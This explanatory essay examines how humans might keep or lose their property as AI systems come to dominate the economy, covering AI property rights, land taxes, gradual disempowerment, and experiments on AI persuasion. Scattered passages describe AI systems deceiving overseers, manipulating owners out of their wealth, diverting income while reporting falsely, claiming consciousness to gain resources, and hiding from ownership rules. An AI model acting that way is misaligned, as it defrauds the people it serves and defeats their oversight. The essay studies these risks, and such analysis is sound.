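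Companies might also stop building AI systems that they couldn't own. Filan wondered whether the proposal was secretly a way to pause AI development. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, suggested a compromise in which the law could give the maker part of an AI's earnings. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes the same suggestion. If the maker got 10%, an AI that cost $1 billion to train would have to earn $10 billion above its running costs before the company broke even. Companies would no longer build systems that could earn only $2 billion or $5 billion, unless they moved to a country that let them own the whole AI.

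The other common objection is that AI systems that own property would soon hold most of the wealth. Assadi told AXRP that this would happen whatever the law was, because AI systems would earn more than people and invest the money. But an AI without rights has no wages to invest, since its earnings go to its owner. It might control a great deal of wealth, and humans might have trouble supervising it, but humans would keep the legal title. Granting AI systems property rights would let wealth pass from humans to AI systems, which could otherwise happen only through fraud or weak control.

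Windfall Trust answers that growth would make up for the loss. If AI systems consumed half of all resources, humans would still gain once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been without AI rights. If those rights raised growth from 3% to 5% a year, for instance, that would take about 36 years. The evidence that rights speed up growth comes from human labour. One study, for example, found that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18%. A freed serf works harder because he keeps the harvest. Developers may be able to train an AI to work hard for nothing, so the gain from freeing it could be much smaller.

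The article also proposes taxing large fortunes, whether they belong to humans or AI systems, and redistributing the money. This would help legacy humans only if the government that collects the tax wanted to give them the money.

### Taxpayers and retirees

Patel thinks AI systems might support humans much as workers now support the old. He estimates that an American with a six-figure income hands over about a fifth of it to old people. Hardly anyone would choose to give that much to elderly strangers, but paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. Patel expects AI systems to pay for the same reason if the tax is moderate and the law lets them prosper, though a tax rate of 99% might drive them away.

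The burden could be very light, since a tax of 0.1% in an economy a thousand times larger than today's would replace all the income people now have. Patel also points out that humans own the factories, power contracts and computers that AI companies will need at first. A company that accepted human law could lease them, and would probably outgrow one that tried to build its own civilisation in the desert.

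But retirees have better protection than legacy humans would. They vote in large numbers, many workers have parents among them, and most workers expect to retire. An AI taxpayer would have no human parents and would never become a legacy human. Even with this protection, American retirees have no property right to their state pensions. In 1960 the Supreme Court upheld the decision to stop paying Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant who had paid into Social Security for 19 years before the government deported him for having been a Communist. The court held that Congress had to be free to change the scheme.

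Kulveit objected that Patel was assuming a friendly government. Patel had argued that institutions can adapt to great change, since an eighteenth-century legal system now governs Apple. Kulveit replied that throughout this time most income has gone to workers, so the government has needed ordinary people as its power base. Kulveit could think of few groups, if any, that had lost all their economic power and kept their political power.

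As this reply shows, Patel's comparison has a gap. The trouble of leaving explains why a taxpayer obeys a tax law, but not why a legislature passes it. Legislatures pass such laws for retirees largely because retirees and their children vote. Legacy humans might still have the vote, so the comparison depends on how much influence it would give them.

### Governments that do not need their people

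In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens pay most of the taxes, work in the ministries and serve as soldiers and police. They can also strike, refuse orders or revolt. AI could remove these dependencies one by one, without anyone intending to weaken citizens. For example, a finance ministry would come to rely on taxes from automated companies, an interior ministry would buy police robots because they were cheaper, and tired civil servants would let AI systems draft their rules.

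Replacing people with AI doesn't take away anyone's vote, but it makes votes easier to ignore. A government that cancels an election today needs thousands of people to go along with it, and it would need fewer if AI did their work. The economic and political changes can also reinforce each other. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on lobbying for laws that favour them, and AI systems may influence what voters want.

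AI systems could acquire political weight without being citizens. Salib and Goldstein take no firm view on whether AI systems should have political rights, but they oppose a right to reproduce, since an AI can copy itself far faster than people can raise children. If each copy could vote, whoever had the most computers to run copies on would win elections.

A related argument, known as the intelligence curse, is that governments and companies will have less reason to spend money on people if their revenue comes from AI instead of workers. It is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. A government funded by taxes from workers gains by educating them, but one funded by taxes from AI companies gains nothing from schools and might do better to spend the money on power stations. In 2022, taxes on company profits supplied only about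 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, and 6.5% in the United States. A large rise in these shares would be an early sign that governments were becoming less dependent on workers.

Government neglect would harm people without property much more than it would harm owners. A retired shareholder needs a registry and a court, not a school that trains people for jobs. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has good reason to provide the registry and the court, because the companies need them too. She is in danger if the companies want different rules for her, or if the government needs money and she is the owner least able to object.

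### Oil states

Oil-producing countries that already get much of their revenue without needing most of their citizens' work differ widely in how they treat those citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had a little over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocratic rulers who took power in the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

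The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who make this comparison, argue that rulers decide how much oil money to share based on the threats they see to their own survival. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power during an armed rebellion in the province of Dhofar and had to win people over. If Eibl and Hertog are right, Omanis got hospitals partly because they could rebel. Legacy humans would be much less able to rebel against a government with robot soldiers.

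Norway's government treats its people very well and doesn't fear a revolt. The country was a stable democracy with reliable courts before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, so good institutions can evidently survive a windfall. But the government has always depended on Norwegians, who still do most of the country's work, pay tax on their wages and serve in its army.

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are closer to a machine economy. Citizens make up roughly a tenth of the population and many have comfortable government jobs, while foreigners with no political rights do nearly all the other work. These states have kept their citizens rich for half a century. They can also deport any worker who causes trouble, and the ruling families control the security forces. To live like Qataris in the machine economy, humans would need similar power over AI workers. They would have to be able to switch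 the AIs off, and would probably have to keep them out of the army and police.

A payment from the state can also shrink in a democracy. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, short of revenue, vetoed about half of the amount set by the usual formula, and each resident received $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that the dividend depended on the legislature's annual budget. The next governor promised to restore the full amount and won, but lawmakers have usually paid less than the formula would give.

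### A house where server racks could stand

Shares and land are safer than a dividend from the state, because the owner doesn't need a new vote each year to keep them. But a legislature can still take them legally. Suppose a woman owns a house on a plot of 1,000 square metres and lives on $100,000 a year from her shares. As a home, the property would rent for $30,000 a year, so at an interest rate of 5% it is worth $600,000. The plot could also hold a data centre with 200 server racks. If each rack earned $50,000 a year after every cost except land, an AI company would pay up to $10 million a year for the site, so at the same interest rate the site is worth $200 million.

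Now the legislature introduces an annual tax on the market value of land. If a site can earn *R* a year, the interest rate is *r* and the tax rate is *t*, a buyer will pay

*R* / (*r* + *t*)

since the income has to cover both the interest and the tax. Her position then depends on the rate:

| Annual tax rate | Price of her land | Annual tax |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | None |
| 1% | $167 million | $1.7 million |
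| 5% | $100 million | $5 million |
| 20% | $40 million | $8 million |
| 95% | $10 million | $9.5 million |

She can't pay even the lowest of these taxes, so she has to sell. At 1% she leaves with a fortune, but at 95% the state takes nearly all the value of the land. In either case she may struggle to find another home, because she would owe the same tax on any plot that machines would bid as much for. The tax applies equally to everyone, but an AI company can pay it out of what it earns on the site.

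Whether such a tax hurts humans as a group depends on who gets the revenue. If the government divided the revenue equally among people, the tax might be one of the best ways to support those who own nothing. If a government that answered to AI systems spent the revenue on computing, the AI systems would receive the income from land that humans own without seizing the land.

A tax on energy or raw materials could have the same effect on people who own no land. An American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. If a machine could earn $10 with each kilowatt-hour and the tax were set at that amount, the household would owe $105,000 a year, more than the woman's income.

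Voters have stopped taxes like this before. Since 1978, California has limited the rise in a home's taxable value to 2% a year until its owner sells. American states also commonly tax farmland according to what it earns as a farm, even if a developer would pay far more for the land. Homeowners and farmers won these rules because politicians needed their support.

Compulsory purchase would be quicker. The American government has to pay a fair price for land it takes, normally based on the most profitable use a buyer could expect to make of it. She would get $200 million if data centres were legal on her street, but only $600,000 if zoning rules allowed nothing but housing and had no prospect of changing. The government could later let an AI company build there. Courts try to stop officials from holding down the price of land they plan to take, so the tactic would work best with an old zoning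 rule or a judge sympathetic to the government.

In 2005 the Supreme Court allowed the city of New London, Connecticut, to take people's homes for a private development that was supposed to bring jobs and tax revenue. The developer never built it. More than forty states responded to homeowners' anger at the decision by restricting such takings, so this protection, too, depends on political influence.

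A court could also leave the woman her property but appoint someone else to manage it. She might be unable to understand an AI company's accounts or a contract written by an AI, much as some very old people can't manage their money now. A guardian who charged 2% a year on $200 million would take $4 million, or 40% of the income at a return of 5%. The guardian might also decide that living on such valuable land was imprudent, and sell the house.

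Congress did something similar to the Osage, a Native American nation in Oklahoma that had become rich from oil. In 1921 it required Osage owners with at least half Native ancestry to have guardians until they could show they were competent. Guardians stole millions of dollars, and some Osage were murdered for their shares of the oil income. The rule's stated purpose was to protect owners from being cheated, which is also the best reason for protecting legacy humans from AI salesmen.

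### Whether AI owners would fear the same laws

The usual reply is that AI owners would oppose such laws because the laws would apply to them too. This argument is stronger for confiscation without payment, which any owner might fear, than for a tax on land. A 5% tax would take half the income from every site in the example, including those that AI systems owned. But humans now own all the land that has an owner. If they still owned most of it, they would pay most of the tax, while AI companies that rented their sites would pay nothing extra and might get a cut in their other taxes.

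Some general rules would barely affect AI owners. Under a 40% inheritance tax, a family whose fortune otherwise stays the same keeps 60% of it after one death and 22% after three, while an AI that never dies would never pay the tax. In Britain, such a tax fell on both dukes and brewers because both eventually died. A competence test would likewise threaten only owners who might fail it. AI systems that expected to become obsolete might oppose one, but the newest and most powerful would have little reason to.

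A commenter on *Beyond control: the strategic case for AI rights* raises the reverse worry, asking why humans, if they still made the laws, wouldn't simply confiscate the wealth of rich AI systems. Another replies, following Salib and Goldstein, that humans would eventually gain more from repeated trade than from confiscation. This is a good reason to leave a useful trading partner alone, but it wouldn't deter AI systems that controlled a legislature from taking the property of people who had nothing to sell.

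Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and non-citizens usually can't vote, yet few governments tax them into ruin, because that would destroy the benefits they bring. Governments also protect foreign shareholders who do no work, because they hope to attract more foreign investment. Legacy humans could also provide investment by reinvesting part of their income. But their savings would matter less and less as their share of the economy's capital shrank.

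### The law in late 2026

No American state lets an AI own property in its own name, and some have explicitly ruled out legal personhood, the status that lets a company own things and sue. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Utah law forbids public bodies to recognise AI systems, rivers, land or animals as legal persons. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would have declared AI systems non-sentient, barred them from owning land, bank accounts or intellectual property, and stopped them from serving as company directors or marrying.

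Pope Leo XIV insists that humans must stay responsible for how they use AI. Legal personhood for AI could make it harder to hold them responsible, because they could blame the AI for what they had done with it. This is a separate worry from the loss of human property, but a cheated shareholder would also find it harder to sue a company that could blame its AI.

Existing law is less clear about an AI whose owner nobody can find. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that keeps collecting subscriptions and paying for its servers after the record of its owner is lost. Such a business might escape tax and undercut competitors who pay it. Fagan would give an AI to its creator when the link between them is traceable, much as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. If nobody can trace the owner of an AI on a shared cloud server, it would go to the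 first person who gained access to it and took control. The government could offer a bounty if the AI wasn't worth capturing otherwise.

These rules would always return an AI and its earnings to a human or a company. They might not work against an AI that was good at hiding, or one that paid a cooperative human to act as its owner.

### Whether such bars protect humans

A ban on AI ownership stops AI systems from building up wealth in their own names, which is the most direct way the human share could shrink. Humans therefore still legally own 100% of the wealth. They also get the income from it if the AI systems that manage it are loyal or have no long-term aims of their own.

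If AI systems do have such aims, the bar leaves them no lawful way to pursue those aims. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that denying AI systems rights would lock them and humans into an arms race, with humans trying to control the systems and the systems learning to deceive humans. Salib and Goldstein add that a fine can't deter an AI with nothing to lose. A law against theft would then give human owners little protection from such an AI.

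On Assadi's rough figures, the chance of human extinction or slavery is 5 to 10% with AI property rights and perhaps twice that without them. At the middle of that range, rights would raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 85% to 92.5%. Someone who cared only about expected income should accept AI property rights if they cost humans less than about 8% of that income. The cost could be far higher. If a fifth of the growth on human-owned wealth went to AI owners each time the economy doubled, humans would have only 12% of the economy after twenty doublings. But they would still be 127,000 times richer than at the start. Most people that rich would give up a lot of money to halve their chance of being killed or enslaved.

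The comparison favours rights only if they halve the risk, and nobody has evidence for that figure. It also assumes that humans would receive their full income if those rights were barred, which they might not if AI managers learned to divert it.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a compromise called the algorithmic corporation, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, and every action would need a digital certificate linking it to the company. The AI managers would have something at stake, because they would lose money and computing power if a court fined the company. The human owners would keep legal title but depend on the managers to report profits honestly. Shareholders who couldn't check the accounts couldn't tell whether they were receiving their full share.

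The case for rights also depends on whether AI systems have lasting goals. Assadi told AXRP in February 2026 that giving property to systems such as Claude 4.5 Opus made no sense, because only an AI with persistent desires could value it. On this view, the state laws of the early 2020s did little harm when they passed, but they could become dangerous once AI systems had such desires. A legislature can easily repeal such a law, but it would have far more trouble taking property back from AI owners who already held most of the wealth, and the attempt could start the conflict that the rights were supposed to prevent.

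## Cultural pressure on human claims

Humans could also lose their property by coming to believe they should not have it. Without any theft or hostile laws, they might give it away, sell it cheaply or vote to end their own claims. In 1856 a teenage prophet named Nongqawuse told the Xhosa people of southern Africa that their dead would rise and bring new herds if the living killed their cattle and destroyed their grain. The Xhosa had already lost much of their land to the British, and a lung disease was killing their cattle, which were most families' main wealth. They killed about 400,000 animals. Some 40,000 people starved, and the colonial government gave much of the emptied land to settlers.

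In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit uses the episode to introduce an argument about culture, claiming that more than one cause would be enough to explain why readers today don't believe the prophecy. One likely cause is that the belief ruined the people who held it, leaving fewer of them to pass it on.

### When ideas no longer need people

The chapter on culture in *Gradual Disempowerment* starts with how harmful ideas have been kept in check. Ideas, customs and tastes spread by copying, and until recently every copy needed a human mind. An idea that harmed its followers badly enough therefore tended to die out with them or be replaced by less harmful ones.

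AI systems are now taking over much of this work. They write articles and songs, recommend what people read next, teach children and keep lonely people company. Nobody has to plan the change, because an AI writer is cheaper than a human one and an AI companion is never busy. Once AI systems learn from one another's output, an idea can spread without any person taking part, as cheating did among the agents in Vaid's experiments. The idea can also change faster than people can find out whether it harms them. The new beliefs then affect the economy and the government, because people who think AI systems deserve more will spend, vote and write their wills accordingly.

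A simple model illustrates why it matters who carries an idea. Suppose that the belief that people should keep what they own competes with the belief that wealth should go to whoever can use it best. In each round of copying, the second belief gains a fraction *a* on the first because it is catchier, but its holders lose a fraction *h* of their influence because they have given things away. Each round then multiplies the ratio of the second belief to the first by

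(1 + *a*)(1 − *h*)

If *a* is 5% and *h* is 10%, the ratio falls by 5.5% a round and the second belief dies out. But an AI loses nothing by repeating the belief, so if AI systems do all the copying, *h* is zero and the ratio grows by 5% a round. The belief would spread this way even if nobody lied or wanted it to. If it started with 1% of the copies, it would have most of them after 95 rounds, or about eight years if a round takes a month.

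The model assumes that beliefs unfavourable to human owners would spread more easily than favourable ones, which is far from certain. As long as people pay for most books, lessons and companions, AI systems have reason to produce ideas that people like. That incentive helps protect human owners, but it would weaken as humans' share of spending fell.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios more generally for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans steadily lose power. If the institutions that support AI development decayed too, progress might stall, or people might notice their losses and resist. Resistance seems less likely when their own beliefs change, because a person who has changed her mind doesn't usually feel that she has lost anything, whereas a shareholder can see that her dividend has fallen.

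### Five-year-olds and voluntary gifts

Economists usually take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares humans to a five-year-old partly to explain why this assumption may stop making sense once people deal with far more capable minds. The child has her own preferences, but her parents can usually change them. They sometimes use force or tricks, but often they just point out consequences, work out what she would want if she thought further ahead, or show her something new. She will probably share their religion and feel warmly about their country.

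Kulveit points out that if the law had to protect adults' minds as it protects children's, economists could no longer make the liberal assumption that adults are the best judges of their own interests. The comparison with children understates adults' ability to protect themselves, since they can hire their own AI advisers and refuse to decide in a hurry. But it also understates the danger, because most children are loved by their parents and eventually outgrow their need for protection, while adults dealing with more capable AIs might have neither advantage.

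Courts already have to decide whether an adult's gift was her own choice. In the English case *Allcard v Skinner*, a woman joined a religious sisterhood in 1871, took a vow of poverty and gave the superior about £7,000. The sisterhood's rules required her to obey the superior and forbade her to seek outside advice without permission, though nobody had lied to her or threatened her. In 1887 the Court of Appeal held that this influence would have entitled her to recover what was left of the money if she had not waited about six years after leaving to ask for it.

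The woman's sincerity did not settle the matter, because the person who received the gift had influenced her decision. By this standard, a court should be suspicious if an owner gives her shares to an AI on the advice of AI systems, even if everything they told her was true. A human lawyer would be little help if he relied on the same systems.

Suppose an owner gives away half her shares because an AI has shown her good evidence that AI systems can suffer and need money to prevent it. If she has checked the evidence and heard the best counterarguments, her gift is as voluntary as any other. If the AI had instead noticed that she was lonely and pretended to be her friend to get the shares, it would have manipulated her, and a court could try to return them.

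But perhaps nobody set out to persuade her. She may have grown up with lessons, jokes and films that treated living off property as shameful, because AI systems copied those most. In that case, there is no wrongdoer to sue. She also can't discard every belief that spread this way, because the belief that heirs deserve their inheritance spread in much the same way. A better test is whether she can still find the opposing case, made well by someone who doesn't gain from her gift, and whether she would change her mind if she learned how she came to hold her belief.

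### Sharing the meat

Beliefs about who may keep what have varied widely. Assadi takes the example of meat-sharing hunters from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who called their economy "socially enforced altruism". Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, the meat traditionally belonged to whoever owned the first arrow to hit the animal. Hunters often borrowed arrows, so the meat could belong to someone who had stayed at home, but that person had to share it.

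If property rests on coordination rather than human nature, as Assadi argues, AI systems and humans could also move from private ownership to enforced sharing. Existing property titles are a natural focal point for coordination only while most people think they matter.

Enforced sharing might leave legacy humans very well off, as long as AI systems counted them as members of the group. Humans would be like the people who stayed in camp, and AI systems would be like the skilled hunters who had to share. But humans would depend on membership instead of ownership, and someone who had owned a great deal would lose most of it.

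Sometimes a change of belief rightly ends a kind of property. In 1833, after decades of campaigning, the British parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire. It paid the owners £20 million and the enslaved people nothing. The abolitionists had the better argument even though the owners' titles were legally valid. A defender of humans' property rights therefore can't object to every loss that begins with persuasion, especially if much of what humans own consists of AI systems that might have interests of their own.

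### The case for sharing control

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argues that humans should be willing to share control with AI systems. People already accept that a child may grow up, use her freedom and become more powerful than her elders. He sees no good reason to deny the same freedom to an AI with a comparable mind just because it runs on a computer. He expects advanced AI systems to have complex preferences and thinks they may well be conscious.

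Barnett also imagines parents who genetically engineer children to serve them. If one of these children developed a harmless wish of her own, such as collecting paperclips, the parents would replace her or rewrite her preferences. Most people would find this horrifying, and he thinks current plans for controlling AI are disturbingly similar.

This is a good argument against owning AI systems with such minds, but a much weaker reason for humans to give up anything else. A child's right to become rich doesn't oblige her neighbours to hand over their savings. A rule against discriminating between biological and artificial minds would also forbid taking someone's house because she is biological.

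Freeing AI systems could still be expensive for their owners. Suppose a woman has $1 million, with $600,000 of it in a company whose value comes entirely from the AI systems it owns. If those systems gain the right to leave and keep their earnings, she might have $400,000 left. Equal treatment could cost humans even more if it meant giving every mind an equal share of income, because AI systems can copy themselves. With a trillion AI systems and eight billion people, humans would get 0.8% of all income. In an economy a million times larger than today's, that would be about 8,000 times their total income today.

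One reply to Barnett is that freedom alone might not make AI systems rich. Competition between copies could push their wages down to the cost of running them, while humans start out with all the wealth. AI systems would then need gifts from humans, or a change in the law, to get a large share of that wealth. How much they get could depend more on what humans believe they deserve than on what they can earn.

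A different objection to Barnett's proposal is that humans would give up their power before they knew whether the AI systems deserved it, and could not get it back if they had been wrong. Kulveit argues similarly in an appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that a wiser humanity might one day decide to hand over control, but that people today are far from their potential and have no right to make such a final decision for everyone who comes after them. Kulveit also warns against defending the modest claim that some form of succession might be good, then acting as though the form we are likely to get would be good.

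Barnett favours extending freedoms cautiously and in stages, so the two disagree more about the eventual goal than about the next step. The objection is strongest against transfers that humans could not reverse. Humans could pay AI systems part of each year's income and stop if it went badly, but property titles or votes would be much harder to recover from a stronger party. However, if AI systems do have interests that matter, delay harms them, because they remain property while humans deliberate.

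### Why the idea of a worthy successor spreads

The main part of Kulveit's essay is about why people might come to believe that AI should replace humanity, not whether it should. Kulveit argues that this belief relieves several kinds of distress by casting the people who build AI as heroes and the outcome as good. Those builders want to think of themselves as good, yet many know the arguments that their work is dangerous. Others grieve at becoming obsolete, dread extinction, fear ending up on the wrong side of history, or struggle to reconcile the danger with their faith in progress.

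People already make arguments that could support such an idea. Some describe humans as cruel apes whose replacement would be no great loss. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", which makes AI succession sound like children inheriting from their parents. Others present succession as inevitable. Kulveit quotes an essay in which Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil argue that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it.

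AI systems can also spread ideas about AI consciousness and rights. Where nobody moderates them, the AI characters that survive best are the ones that get people to protect them and give them resources, often by claiming to be conscious. Developers discourage such claims because they want their products to seem harmless and content to serve. Kulveit thinks the overall effect is unclear but expects it to favor these ideas.

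Kulveit's approach allows that a belief can be both comforting and true. The opposite belief, that AI systems have no claims, is very convenient for anyone who owns them. The analysis gives people a reason to look harder at an argument they find flattering, but it can't establish whether Barnett is right. Kulveit also says the idea of succession is less common than other ways for AI builders to ease their consciences, such as the thought that it is better for good people to build AI first.

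### What persuasion experiments have found

Most of these worries would be remote if AI systems could change people's minds only slightly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. The average version tested moved them 9.4 points compared with a control group, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move them 15.9. In a follow-up on one model, 36 to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

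The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and tailoring the argument to the person added less than a point. The most persuasive methods also tended to produce less accurate claims, with about 30% inaccurate under the strongest combination. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on a separate study in *Nature*, reports that about a third of that study's effect lasted a month. But Nature Asia (2025) notes that the study's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

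In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human experts in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. An AI limited to human speed and message length did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders made more false claims.

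The same researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to give money away. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. Both effects had disappeared when the participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. In the experiments on political issues, the AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

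But even a short-lived effect could be enough to make people give up property. The charity kept the money after its donors had stopped being unusually generous, and an owner who signs away her house needs to be persuaded only on the day she signs. If a law delayed large gifts to AI systems by a year and let the owner cancel at any time, much of the effect would have time to wear off, though the law would do little against an adviser who talked to her every day.

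Getting people to act is also different from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after talking to an AI. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the AI had the most influence on the actions of people who already agreed. If the same holds for property, the owners most at risk of being persuaded to give it up might be those who already feel guilty about their wealth.

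The closest test found a much smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied support for universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone that legacy humans might live on. They built a chatbot and let 3,160 Americans use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants got a version that quietly argued against their view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation in which the AI openly argued against participants' views moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects equal about 1 and 21 percentage points of support.

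About 40% of people with the altered chatbot never saw it mention basic income. For the rest, it usually made only a passing remark, and people whose habits gave it more chances to bring up the subject were no more persuaded. People with the altered chatbot also rated it as more biased than people with the ordinary one rated theirs, and were less willing to keep using it. A company that tried to persuade its users to give up their property this way would probably achieve little and lose customers.

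This is good evidence against one quick way people might come to give up their claims, but not much evidence about the slower one described in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Velez and colleagues changed one chatbot on one subject for eight weeks, while everything else their participants read, watched and heard stayed the same. No experiment has followed children who learned from AI teachers and grew up with AI friends. Nor did any of these studies ask people to give up something they depended on. The donors gave away pennies they had just received, and might have been much less willing to give up their homes.

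### Wary people and AI systems trained on human culture

Public opinion currently favours caution. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data reports a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People this wary are unlikely to vote soon to transfer their savings to AI systems.

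People can be wary of AI without supporting human owners. Many Americans own almost nothing, and they might vote to tax the shareholders of AI companies. Such a tax could help humans as a group if the money went to other humans. But it could also get people used to the idea that living off property is illegitimate, and AI systems might later use that idea against all human owners.

AI systems might instead defend human claims, because they learn from human culture. Assadi wrote in January 2026 that AI systems did not seem to have a particularly alien culture, and that most leading models had values closer to his own than the average person did. Their training gives them far more knowledge of human law and custom than a conqueror from another continent would have. It might also make them care slightly about people, though that would do more to protect people's survival than their property.

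Human culture also contains plenty of arguments against people who own things and do no work. John Stuart Mill complained that landlords "grow richer, as it were in their sleep", and John Maynard Keynes looked forward to the "euthanasia of the rentier", by which he meant the end of income from owning scarce capital. An AI that had learned from this culture could use human arguments to defend a retired shareholder's dividends or to argue that she should give them up. Assadi says no politician's moral reasoning seems to him as good as Claude's. An owner who felt the same way would find it hard to disagree if Claude told her that she had more than her share.
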